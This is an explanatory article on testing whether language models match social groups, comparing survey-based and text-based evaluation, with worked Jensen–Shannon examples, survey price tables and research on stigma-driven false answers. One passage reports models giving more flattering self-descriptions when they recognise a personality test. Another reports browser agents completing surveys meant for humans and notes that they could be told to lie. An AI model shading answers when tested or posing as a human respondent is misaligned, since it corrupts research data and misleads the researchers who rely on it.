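# Testing whether a language model writes like a social group: comparison with human-written text instead of survey answers

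## Two ways to test whether a language model matches a group

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from text by many people, and with a suitable prompt it can write as a Republican, a German or a member of a dieting forum might. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to use such models in place of groups of people who share a demographic trait, a political leaning or membership of an online community. The literature often calls such a group a subgroup.

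A researcher who uses a language model as a substitute for a subgroup has to check that the model matches the subgroup. Most studies use *survey-based evaluation*, which compares the model's answers to multiple-choice questions with the answers the subgroup gave in a survey. *Text-based evaluation* compares text that the model writes (synthetic text) with text that the subgroup's members wrote (reference text).

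### What such models are for, and how researchers make them

Researchers are drawn to simulating respondents with a language model mainly because it costs less than surveying people. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed that social scientists try out question wordings and hypotheses on a model before paying human participants; the model's part in one of their studies cost $29. Marketing scholars have proposed using simulated respondents, or "silicon samples", for early work such as pretests and pilot studies, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). Other researchers want to study people they cannot easily question. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical and potentially unethical to screen members of online communities for eating disorders, so they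 gave a screening questionnaire to models trained on the communities' posts.

Other studies are motivated by the concern that a widely used model could spread one population's opinions at the expense of others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examine whose views a model expresses when nobody has asked it to represent anyone.

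A language model that matches a group poorly can mislead the people who rely on it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used simulated respondents to find the demographic segment in which an attitude is most common, as a marketing team might. In 50 to 72 percent of cases, the result differed from the segment in the real survey data.

One of the two ways to make a model resemble a subgroup is *steering*, which means telling the model in the prompt whose point of view to write from. Santurkar and colleagues tried three versions: they gave the group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, put it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) also gives the model evidence about the group. Its few-shot prompt includes five other questions, with the share of the group that actually gave each answer. Steering can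 be used with almost any model because it needs no access to the model's internals.

*Fine-tuning* means training the model further on the subgroup's own text, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The researcher needs access to those numbers, enough text and some computing power, though the amounts can be modest. Chu and colleagues needed about three hours on four data-centre processors for each community. They warn that earlier models fine-tuned on a group's posts often could not follow varied instructions, such as a request to fill in a questionnaire.

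*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with steering on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. The fine-tuned model, trained on Reddit posts by members of each group, came closer to the share of people who chose each answer. Steering was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, but neither method matched the correlations in the human answers.

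### Survey-based evaluation step by step

Durmus and colleagues' study of opinion around the world shows the procedure.

1. They took a question with fixed options from an international survey. One asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation.
2. They worked out the group's shares, dividing the number of respondents in a country who chose each option by the number who answered. About 31 percent of Russians chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1 percent "morally acceptable".
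3. They put the question to the model and recorded the probability it gave to each option. With no country in the prompt, "morally unacceptable" received 0.8 percent. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, it received 73.9 percent, and "morally acceptable" received 0.5 percent.
4. They computed how far the model's shares lay from the group's, turned the distance into a similarity score, and averaged the scores over all questions.

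In the Russian example, steering shifted the model's answers in the right direction but much too far. Real Russians chose "morally acceptable" more often than the other moral verdict, but that verdict almost vanished from the model's answers.

Studies differ most in how they obtain the model's share for each answer option. Santurkar and colleagues used the probability that the model's next word would be "A", "B" and so on. Williams and colleagues had the model answer each question 500 times and counted the answers. A third method is to ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found that for models trained to follow instructions, this works better than using next-word probabilities.

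### The Jensen–Shannon distance

For the fourth step Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a number from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. It compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them. If P is the group's shares, Q the model's and M their average, the formula, which *CultureBank* (2024) sets out for the same survey questions, is

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ).

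D(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, divide each share in P by the matching share in M, take the logarithm (here to base 2), multiply by the share in P, and add up the results.

Suppose 60 percent of a group choose option A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C, while the model's shares are 40, 40 and 20 percent.

| Option | Group (P) | Model (Q) | Midpoint (M) | P × log₂(P/M) | Q × log₂(Q/M) |
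|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.158 | −0.129 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.067 | 0.077 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.083 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.033 | 0.031 |

The average of the two sums is about 0.032 bits, which is the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*. Its square root, about 0.18, is the *distance*. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives a match of about 0.82. Some papers report the divergence and others the distance, so 0.032 in one paper and 0.18 in another can be the same result.

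*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives three reasons for preferring this measure to the plain Kullback–Leibler divergence: its value doesn't depend on the order of the two sets of shares, it cannot exceed 1, and it is a distance in the mathematical sense.

This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the group's.

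A match of 0.82 is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about the group and guessed equal shares for the three options would score 0.72.

### Where survey scores began and where they stand

Argyle and colleagues gave the field its vocabulary. They prompted GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, with short life descriptions taken from real survey participants, and coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They set four criteria:

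- readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones;
- readers can infer from a response the kind of person the prompt described;
- the response follows naturally from that description in form, tone and content;
- ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data.

In their test on the 2012 US presidential election, the model's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney was 0.391, compared with 0.404 among the survey's respondents. For independents in 2020, however, simulated and reported votes were almost uncorrelated. The same paper includes an early comparison of text. People and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and human raters judged the lists.

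Santurkar and colleagues then turned opinion polls into a general test. Their OpinionQA dataset holds 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, with answers from 60 US demographic groups. For most of the nine models they tested, the answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Steering brought most models' answers a little closer to those of the chosen group, but the models still represented some groups better than others. Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with 2,556 questions.

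Later studies use other scales. Hu and colleagues give 0 to a guess that every answer has an equal share and 100 to a perfect match. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how many randomly chosen members of the population would give an equally accurate estimate. The scales make the same gap look very different on the single question worked out above.

| Score | Model (40/40/20) | Guess of equal shares |
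|---|---|---|
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hu and colleagues' score, out of 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Bang and colleagues' worth in respondents | about 9 | about 4 |

On Hu and colleagues' scale, the best of 45 models scored 40.80 across 20 datasets in 2025, and the leading models did worse when simulating a specific group than a whole population. The newest models are better but still limited. In December 2026, Bang and colleagues reported that the strongest of sixteen models, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents on older surveys and 49 on polls taken after its training. For a subgroup, it was worth 27 of the group's members, or 163 when the prompt included the whole population's real result for the question. That result alone was worth only 15. Current models are therefore much better at adjusting a real survey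 result to a subgroup than at producing the subgroup's answers without one.

Chen and colleagues found in July 2026 that models reproduced overall answer shares fairly well, especially when asked for percentages, but predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 10 percent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

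Training seems to affect whether a model shrinks or exaggerates group differences. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models trained only to continue text shrink these differences to about 70 percent of their real size, while models trained further to be assistants roughly double them. A model can also reverse a difference. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra portrayed older Italians and Poles as lonelier than younger ones, while surveys in both countries show the opposite.

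### Text-based evaluation step by step

Text-based evaluation follows the same steps but compares writing instead of survey answers. He, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied it to American liberals and conservatives in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*

1. They collected the reference text: Twitter posts about COVID-19 and abortion, which they sorted by the political leaning of the news outlets each user shared.
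2. They produced the synthetic text by asking models for posts on the same topics, with and without steering. Each model wrote 2,000 posts per topic.
3. They measured the same feature in both sets. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, scored every post for eleven emotions, including anger, joy and fear.
4. They computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of emotion shares and subtracted it from 1.

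The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example. Suppose a classifier scores posts for anger, sadness and joy. Each emotion's share is its summed score over all the posts, divided by the total for all three emotions. If the group's posts are 60 percent anger, 30 percent sadness and 10 percent joy, and the model's are 40, 40 and 20, the distance is again about 0.18 and the match about 0.82.

Unlike a survey percentage, which is a proportion of respondents, each share here is a proportion of all the emotion the classifier detected. A 60 percent share for anger therefore does not imply that 60 percent of the members are angry. The result also depends on the classifier, and the one He and colleagues used for emotions scored 0.713 on a standard test where 1 is perfect.

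Measuring emotion can distinguish people who hold the same position but express it very differently. In an example from He and colleagues, two people post in favour of face masks. One calls masks a sign of love for the community, and the other grieves over lives lost where people refused to wear them. A question about support for masks would group both writers together.

To compare meaning more broadly, researchers use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Each post becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and each collection of posts becomes a cloud of points. Chu and colleagues measured the gap between the human and synthetic clouds with the Fréchet distance, which compares their centres and spreads. Embeddings can also turn free text back into survey answers. *Answering the persona,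 not the person* describes a method in which a model writes a free response about a product and a program places it on a rating scale according to its similarity to reference statements. Over 57 product surveys, the method ranked the products by purchase intent with about 90 percent of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice.

The two designs differ in more than the format of the answers.

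| | Survey-based evaluation | Text-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The question, its wording and every permitted answer | The source of the human text, the topics and the feature to measure |
| What people and the model produce | Both choose among the same options in reply to the same question | Members write posts for their own reasons; the model writes posts on request |
| What the result can show | Whether the model's opinions divide as the group's do on the questions asked | Whether the model's writing resembles the group's in the measured feature, such as emotion or meaning |

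Doing well on one test doesn't show that a model would do well on the other. A model could reproduce a group's split of opinion on abortion in prose that no member would write, or copy the group's angry tone while getting its opinions wrong. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a model that agrees with a group on multiple-choice questions also agrees with it in open-ended writing, which is what people mostly use these models for.

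### The argument for using text

Chu and colleagues make the most explicit case for preferring text. Set out as numbered premises, it runs as follows.

1. Surveys cost money and take time, particularly when the group is marginalised or hard to reach.
2. Answers on sensitive topics such as mental health may be biased, because of stigma and because people tend to answer in ways that make them look good (social desirability bias).
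3. Surveys miss important parts of how people express themselves, such as their emotional reactions.
4. Online communities do not correspond to clear demographic categories, so a researcher often cannot tell which survey respondents to compare the model with.

They conclude that comparing synthetic text with the group's original text is "significantly more scalable, unbiased, and cost-effective". Calling the comparison "unbiased" also assumes that the posts a researcher can collect represent the group more accurately than its survey answers would.

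## What surveys cost and how stigma changes the answers

Chu and colleagues' first two premises are that surveys cost too much and that people do not answer sensitive questions truthfully. The first can be tested against published price lists, and the second against several decades of research on false answers.

### What a survey costs

The cheapest way to question a national sample is an omnibus, a survey that a polling company runs on a fixed schedule and in which each customer buys a few questions. YouGov, which polls online, charges a $300 entry fee plus $500 per question for 1,000 American adults, and delivers the answers the next business day. Two other American research organisations, SSRS and NORC, charge $1,000 for each of the first few questions and require at least three. Commissioning a separate survey costs more. RAND, a policy research institute, charges $19,500 for a five-minute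 survey of 1,000 adults.

| Survey | Respondents | List price |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov omnibus, three questions | 1,000 adults | $1,800 |
| SSRS omnibus, three questions | 1,000 adults | $3,000 |
| NORC omnibus, three questions | about 1,000 adults | $3,000 |
| RAND, five minutes | 1,000 adults | $19,500 |
| RAND, ten minutes | 1,000 adults | $37,000 |
| RAND, five minutes | 1,000 people aged 12 to 21 | $52,000 |

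RAND charges more to survey narrower populations. A young respondent costs 2.7 times as much as an adult. Costs also differ between surveys of similar design. *Examining Variation in Survey Costs across Surveys* (Olson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2024) used cost records from two academic survey centres and found that the cost of a completed questionnaire varied substantially between surveys.

Surveying a large group is fairly inexpensive. If a group makes up a third of the population, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 330 of its members, enough to estimate a percentage to within about 5 points. The survey costs $1,800 and takes a day or two.

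### Finding the members of a rare group

The cost is very different for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population and appears on no list. How many members a researcher needs depends on the margin of error, the distance on either side of an estimate that covers the true value in 95 of 100 samples:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Here p is the share of the group who give a certain answer, and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, where 400 respondents give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or 4.9 percentage points. To find 400 members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, a researcher has to screen about 40,000 people.

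Twenty surveys of 2,000 adults, with one question each, would cost $21,000 at YouGov's rate, without any questions on the topic itself. Forty surveys of 1,000 people from SSRS or NORC would cost $120,000, but their three-question minimum means that price would include two questions on the topic. Both totals assume that each survey reaches new people. RAND's adult panel, the pool of people who have agreed to take its surveys, has 13,000 members. About 130 would belong to the group, so the margin of error would be 8.6 points even if all of them took part.

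Forty thousand is also a minimum, because it counts only people who answer. If one person in ten accepts the invitation, the researcher has to contact 400,000. Real samples are also less precise than the formula implies, partly because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population. For one omnibus survey of about 1,000 adults, NORC reported a design effect of 1.81, meaning the variance of the estimates was 1.81 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. This raised the margin of error from about 2.9 points to 3.9. With the same design effect, a margin of 4.9 points for the rare group would require surveying 724 members, and finding them would require screening 72,400 people.

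The screening question may itself be sensitive. If half the members of a stigmatised group deny belonging to it, the researcher has to screen 80,000 people to find 400, and those 400 will be the members most open about belonging.

SSRS sells extra interviews with parents, young people or Hispanic adults, groups that polling companies can easily identify. A company is much less likely to know which of its panel members belong to an online dieting community.

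### Free surveys and the costs of text

Researchers who evaluate language models seldom pay these prices, because they reuse surveys that someone else has paid for. Santurkar and colleagues took their questions and answers from existing polls. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from eleven public datasets, including the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. RAND offers its survey data for free, according to *American Parents Panel Pricing*. Evaluators therefore pay almost nothing for human answers from a group that large public surveys already cover.

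Existing survey answers can be reused only if someone has already asked the right people the right question. Zhao and colleagues' datasets come mostly from North America and Europe. In a public survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has about ten members, and a percentage based on ten people has a margin of error of 31 percentage points.

Comparing text also takes money and human labor. Chu and colleagues collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023. Twitter, now called X, announced in 2023 that it would end free access to its data interface, so repeating the collection would require a fee. Chu and colleagues also needed one person to judge how closely the synthetic tweets resembled the real ones, and two experts on eating disorders to judge whether both carried similar harmful messages. Human reading is expensive in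 surveys too. NORC charges $1,500 to sort the answers to an open-ended question into categories, which is more than it charges to ask a multiple-choice question.

The first premise therefore holds for small groups that no survey has covered, including the communities Chu and colleagues studied, but it is weak for political parties, age groups or whole countries. Text also scales well only when a program can do the measuring. A classifier can score a seventh community with almost no extra work, whereas experts would have to read a new set of texts.

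### Refusing, skipping and answering falsely

*Stigma* is society's disapproval of a trait, such as a mental illness, which puts people known to have it at risk of losing respect, work or relationships. *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys* (Jann, Krumpal and Wolter, 2019) describes how people can protect themselves from that risk by refusing to answer or by answering untruthfully. Refusing the whole survey, skipping one question and answering falsely each produce a different error.

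Refusals and skipped questions distort a result only if the people who stay silent differ from those who answer. The size of the distortion is the share who stay silent multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Suppose 40 percent of people skip a question about a behaviour, and 20 percent of them engage in it, compared with 10 percent of those who answer. The true figure is 14 percent, but the survey gives 10 percent, which is too low by 0.4 × 10, or 4 points, even though everyone who answered told the truth.

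*Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) reports that in a large German survey in 2006, 20.7 percent of respondents gave no household income, 14.2 percent gave no voting intention (a figure that includes "don't know"), and 0.3 percent gave no age. Some people also stop taking a survey altogether when they reach a sensitive question, according to the Duke Initiative on Survey Methodology's *Tipsheet* (2020).

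People also skip questions about income, which is not a shameful subject, so skipping a question is not always a sign of stigma. Krumpal follows the survey researchers Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan in separating three reasons why a question is sensitive. It may be too private whatever the answer is. A truthful answer may be dangerous if an employer or the police learn of it. Or a truthful answer may break a social norm, in which case the question is sensitive only for people who would have to give that answer. Only the last reason produces *social desirability bias*, the tendency to claim approved attitudes and behaviour and deny disapproved ones.

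False answers differ from ordinary mistakes in a way that Krumpal writes as a sum:

answer = true value + bias + random error.

Random errors, such as a misread question, tend to cancel out when many people answer, but stigma shifts most people's answers in the same direction. A larger sample therefore makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Psychologists distinguish two mechanisms behind the bias. In *impression management*, a person knows the truth and misleads someone else, such as the interviewer. In *self-deception*, people mainly mislead themselves, giving answers that protect a flattering self-image. Privacy helps against impression management but does little against self-deception. Switching from questionnaires to posts does little against self-deception either, because someone who sincerely believes that her eating is normal will write so both on an anonymous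 form and online. People also feel social pressure when they post.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reduces the theory to four conditions. Respondents must have a person or organisation in mind, possibly themselves. They must think that this audience can learn or guess their answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one will have bad consequences for them. If any condition is missing, the theory predicts no bias.

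The conditions can hold for one group and fail for another. Blair and colleagues point out that people may want to hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. When comparing a model with subgroups, this difference in bias between groups matters as much as the size of the bias. If two groups understate a trait by the same number of points, the survey still measures the difference between them correctly, but if only one group hides the trait, the survey can show a false difference or conceal a real one.

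### Answers checked against records

The most direct way to measure false answers is to ask people about something that an independent record also shows. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau asked recent university graduates about parts of their academic history that reflected well or badly on them, then checked their answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to answer a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice or a web form.

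Graduates reported more sensitive information on the web than to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Answers to a recorded voice fell in between. Whether graduates found a question sensitive depended partly on what their own records showed. Because the records also covered people who had not replied, the researchers could separate the effect of false answers from the effect of who took part, which most comparisons of survey methods cannot do.

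In the 1952 American National Election Study, 74 percent of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63 percent. Social desirability bias may not explain all of this 11-point gap, because voters may have been more willing to take the survey and some respondents may have misremembered whether they voted.

Tourangeau and Yan's review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007) covers research on drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour. They conclude that false reporting on such topics is quite common and depends largely on the situation. People more or less deliberately edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with third parties. According to Blair and colleagues, the review also includes evidence that 30 to 70 percent of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use.

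Chu and colleagues cite one source for the bias, Gordon's *Social Desirability Bias* (1987), a *Teaching of Psychology* article that demonstrates the bias and presents a technique for reducing it. The article supports the claim that the bias exists, but it isn't evidence of how much the bias distorts answers about mental health. Tourangeau and Yan's review would have been a stronger reference.

### How a list experiment works

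No record exists for most sensitive topics, so researchers often use a *list experiment*, which estimates how common a trait is without requiring anyone to admit to it.

In a list experiment, researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group receives a list of harmless statements and reports how many apply, but not which. The other group receives the same list with the sensitive statement added. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. If the average is 1.90 without the statement and 2.12 with it, the estimate is 22 percent. If only 14 percent admit to the trait when an interviewer asks directly, the direct question understates the share by an estimated 8 percentage points.

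Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey taken after Kenya's 2007 election. The four harmless items included seeing campaign posters and reading about the campaign in the newspaper. Some respondents saw a fifth item about receiving money from a party or politician, and others saw one about voting for someone because of money. The table gives the share of each group that reported each count.

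| Items that applied | Four harmless items | With "received money" | With "voted because of money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 37.8% | 42.9% | 35.9% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 5 | – | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Average count | 1.73 | 1.93 | 1.96 |

Based on these averages, about 20 percent of Kenyans received money and about 23 percent voted a certain way because of it. Direct questions gave a similar figure for receiving money but a clearly lower one for being influenced by it. People were apparently willing to say a politician had paid them but less willing to say the money had influenced their vote.

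The two estimates also show how imprecise the method is. The estimated share of people influenced by money is larger than the estimated share who received it, which cannot be true of the actual shares. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance easily explains the reversal.

A list experiment also assumes that people count honestly and that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how they count the others. If every item applies to someone, giving the highest possible count reveals their answer to the sensitive one. The method doesn't correct for self-deception, because it hides answers only from other people.

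### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017, published or not. They analysed 264 that had both a list estimate and an estimate from direct questioning, and where the original researchers had expected a bias. In the table, a minus sign means that the direct estimate was lower than the list estimate.

| Topic | Expected error in direct answers | Average difference, in points | 95% interval | Studies |
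|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too low | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Too high | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too low | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Too low | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
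| All topics | Too low | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Too high | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

Several of these figures are wrong in the article's running text, including one with the wrong sign. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects them.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically smaller than 10 points but depends heavily on the topic. It is largest where a truthful answer can be dangerous. They were surprised to find that the average bias is indistinguishable from zero for prejudice, which researchers had long expected people to hide. Even among topics where researchers expected answers to be too low, they estimate that the bias in a single new setting is likely to be between −26 and +19 points.

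These averages aren't conclusive for mental health. Blair and colleagues analyse only political topics separately, and they had no records to check most answers against. If people also lie in list experiments, the true bias is larger than the table implies. List experiments are also so imprecise that they often miss a moderate bias. A more cautious conclusion is that average biases as large as 10 or 15 points are unlikely in most of these fields.

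Small average errors are also compatible with the high rates of denial among drug users. When people hide a trait, the error in percentage points equals the percentage who have the trait multiplied by the share of them who deny it. If 5 percent of a population use a drug and half of them deny it, a survey finds 2.5 percent. The error is only 2.5 points, although the survey has missed half the users.

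The same rate of denial causes a much larger error in a group that forms around a stigmatised behaviour. If 80 percent of a community's members engage in the behaviour and half of them deny it, the survey underestimates its prevalence by 40 percentage points. Averages from national samples may therefore understate the error for communities like those that Chu and colleagues studied. But members who are proud of the behaviour have less reason to hide it.

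In the example above, where the true figure was 22 percent but the survey recorded 14, a model that reproduced the true figure would score 0.91 on the match based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, while one that reproduced the survey's 14 percent would score a perfect 1. An error of this size can change the ranking of two good models. It cannot explain the largest gaps between models and surveys, such as the Russian example from Durmus and colleagues, where the model's share for "morally unacceptable" was more than 40 points too high.

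### What reduces the bias, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. ICMA's *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect* reports a Pew Research Center comparison in which the share of people who said they were satisfied with their family life was 18 points higher when an interviewer asked by telephone than when people answered on the web. Pew had no record of anyone's true satisfaction, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the web answers were the honest ones, but it agrees with what Kreuter and colleagues found when they had records.

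Self-completion doesn't make the estimate less precise, and it can save money. In 2022 NORC randomly assigned people to a version of the General Social Survey that began with an interviewer's visit or one that began with an invitation to answer online. NORC's *Mode-Sequencing Insights from the General Social Survey* reports that the two versions produced comparable results and neither had a better response rate, but each completed interview cost less when the web came first.

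A survey method that gets more honest answers could still get fewer respondents. Some researchers suspect this trade-off, but there was little evidence for it when *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* (Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau, 2010) looked for it in a survey of alumni whose answers could be checked against records.

List experiments cost far more, and they pay in precision. Only half the respondents see the sensitive item, and the harmless items add noise to their answers. Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, when half the sample sees each list, as

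variance = [ p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C ] / (N − 1),

where p is the true share with the trait, N is the number of respondents, V is the variance of the count of harmless items, and C is the covariance between that count and the trait. In past studies V averaged 0.75 and C 0.025. With 2,000 respondents and p at one half, the standard error is 4.09 points. For a direct question it is 1.10. The list estimate is therefore about 14 times as variable, and it would take 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

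With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment gives a more accurate estimate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. By that standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Differences between subgroups are even harder to detect. With 2,000 respondents, two groups have to differ by more than 20 points before a list experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

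List experiments need larger samples, which multiplies the screening required to find members of a rare group. A list experiment with 400 members would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 5,150 members, which means screening about 515,000 people if the group is 1 percent of the population. A better design, in which every respondent answers two lists and only one contains the sensitive item, cuts the variance by about half.

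The second premise is therefore strongest for small groups with something serious to hide, which are also the most expensive to survey. For other groups, an online questionnaire removes part of the bias at no extra cost.

### Models that flatter themselves

When a survey is used to evaluate a model, the model's answers can also lean towards the socially desirable option. Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave models a "Big Five" personality questionnaire and varied how many of its questions appeared in one prompt. When a prompt contained more questions, the models described themselves more favourably, for example as more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations and those of Meta's Llama 3 by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would move an average person past about 88 percent of the population.

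The pattern suggests that the models detected from the questions that they were taking a personality test. A model has no reputation to lose, so the cause presumably lies in its training, either in the human text it learned from or in the later stage that rewards answers people like. Xu and Malkin (2026) review more recent work in *A Penny for Your Prompts* and likewise describe models' survey answers as more positive and less diverse than people's.

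This can mislead an evaluator in two ways. If the people and the model both shift their answers toward what is socially approved, their answers match but are inaccurate. If the people answer candidly and the model doesn't, a low score reflects how the model answers questionnaires and may reveal little about how it writes. The same bias could affect any study in which a model answers a questionnaire in place of people, as in the eating-disorder test used by Chu and colleagues.

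### Survey answers that a model wrote

Language models have also begun to affect the human side of the comparison, because some respondents let a model write their answers. To measure how often this happens, Xu and Malkin paid 250 Americans in July and August 2025 to answer a short survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes and every copy and paste. They suspected a respondent of using a model if the person copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using one at the end.

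The result depended almost entirely on where the respondents came from. The rule flagged 8 percent of those who took the standard five-minute survey on Prolific, a recruitment service aimed at academic researchers, compared with 83.7 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A longer survey on Prolific produced no more suspected use than the short one.

Answers suspected of being written by a language model differed from the others in length, content and variety. The figures below come from a question about how drone operators should handle people's data.

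| | Suspected model answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 31 words | 12 words |
| Median number of themes | 4 | 1 |
| Average similarity in meaning, from embeddings | 0.535 | 0.347 |
| Asked for the data to be deleted | 11.1% | 29.6% |

Each answer suspected of being written with a model was broader in content, but these answers were more alike. Suspected users' multiple-choice answers also differed from those of other respondents on six of nine questions about opinion or experience. For instance, suspected users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms.

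Xu and Malkin had no proof of who wrote any answer. Of the 46 respondents they suspected of using a model, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, whereas 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore reflect the recruitment service rather than model use. Xu and Malkin also suggest that careless clicking might explain the multiple-choice results. Only 67.4 percent of the suspected model users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9 percent of the rest, although all the models that Xu and Malkin tried got it right.

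If the deletion figures do reflect the difference between people and models, then a survey with 8 percent of its answers from a model would show the share asking for deletion falling from 29.6 to 28.1 percent, a smaller error than most of the social desirability biases above. With 83.7 percent of answers from a model, the share would fall to 14.1 percent. An evaluator who used such a survey as the human standard would mostly be comparing a model with other models, and would probably find a good match. Free-text answers from paid respondents would be no safer as reference text.

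The remedies Xu and Malkin tried had mixed results. When they asked Prolific respondents to promise not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8 percent to zero, but each group had 50 people, so the drop could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5 percent of respondents of using AI, and 29.4 percent gave irrelevant or one-word replies.

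Browser agents operate web pages on a user's behalf, so the user doesn't have to copy anything. Xu and Malkin found no sign of them among their respondents, so in February 2026 they tested three themselves. Google's Gemini agent refused the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude agent completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version and none of 30 when the survey asked for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version and 7 of 30 at the human-only version. Agents that finished nearly always reported that an AI had filled in the form, though Xu and Malkin note that a user could instruct an agent to lie.

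## Whom the human-written text represents

Chu and colleagues call comparison with human-written text "unbiased". Whether they are right depends on who wrote the text, why they wrote it, and which members of the group produced writing that the researcher never obtained.

### Three kinds of reference text

Most text-based studies use posts that people wrote for their own reasons. Both He and colleagues and Chu and colleagues took theirs from Twitter. Nobody had asked the users a question, so they weren't adjusting their words for an interviewer. But the researcher has to guess who wrote the posts, and one person may contribute a thousand while another contributes none.

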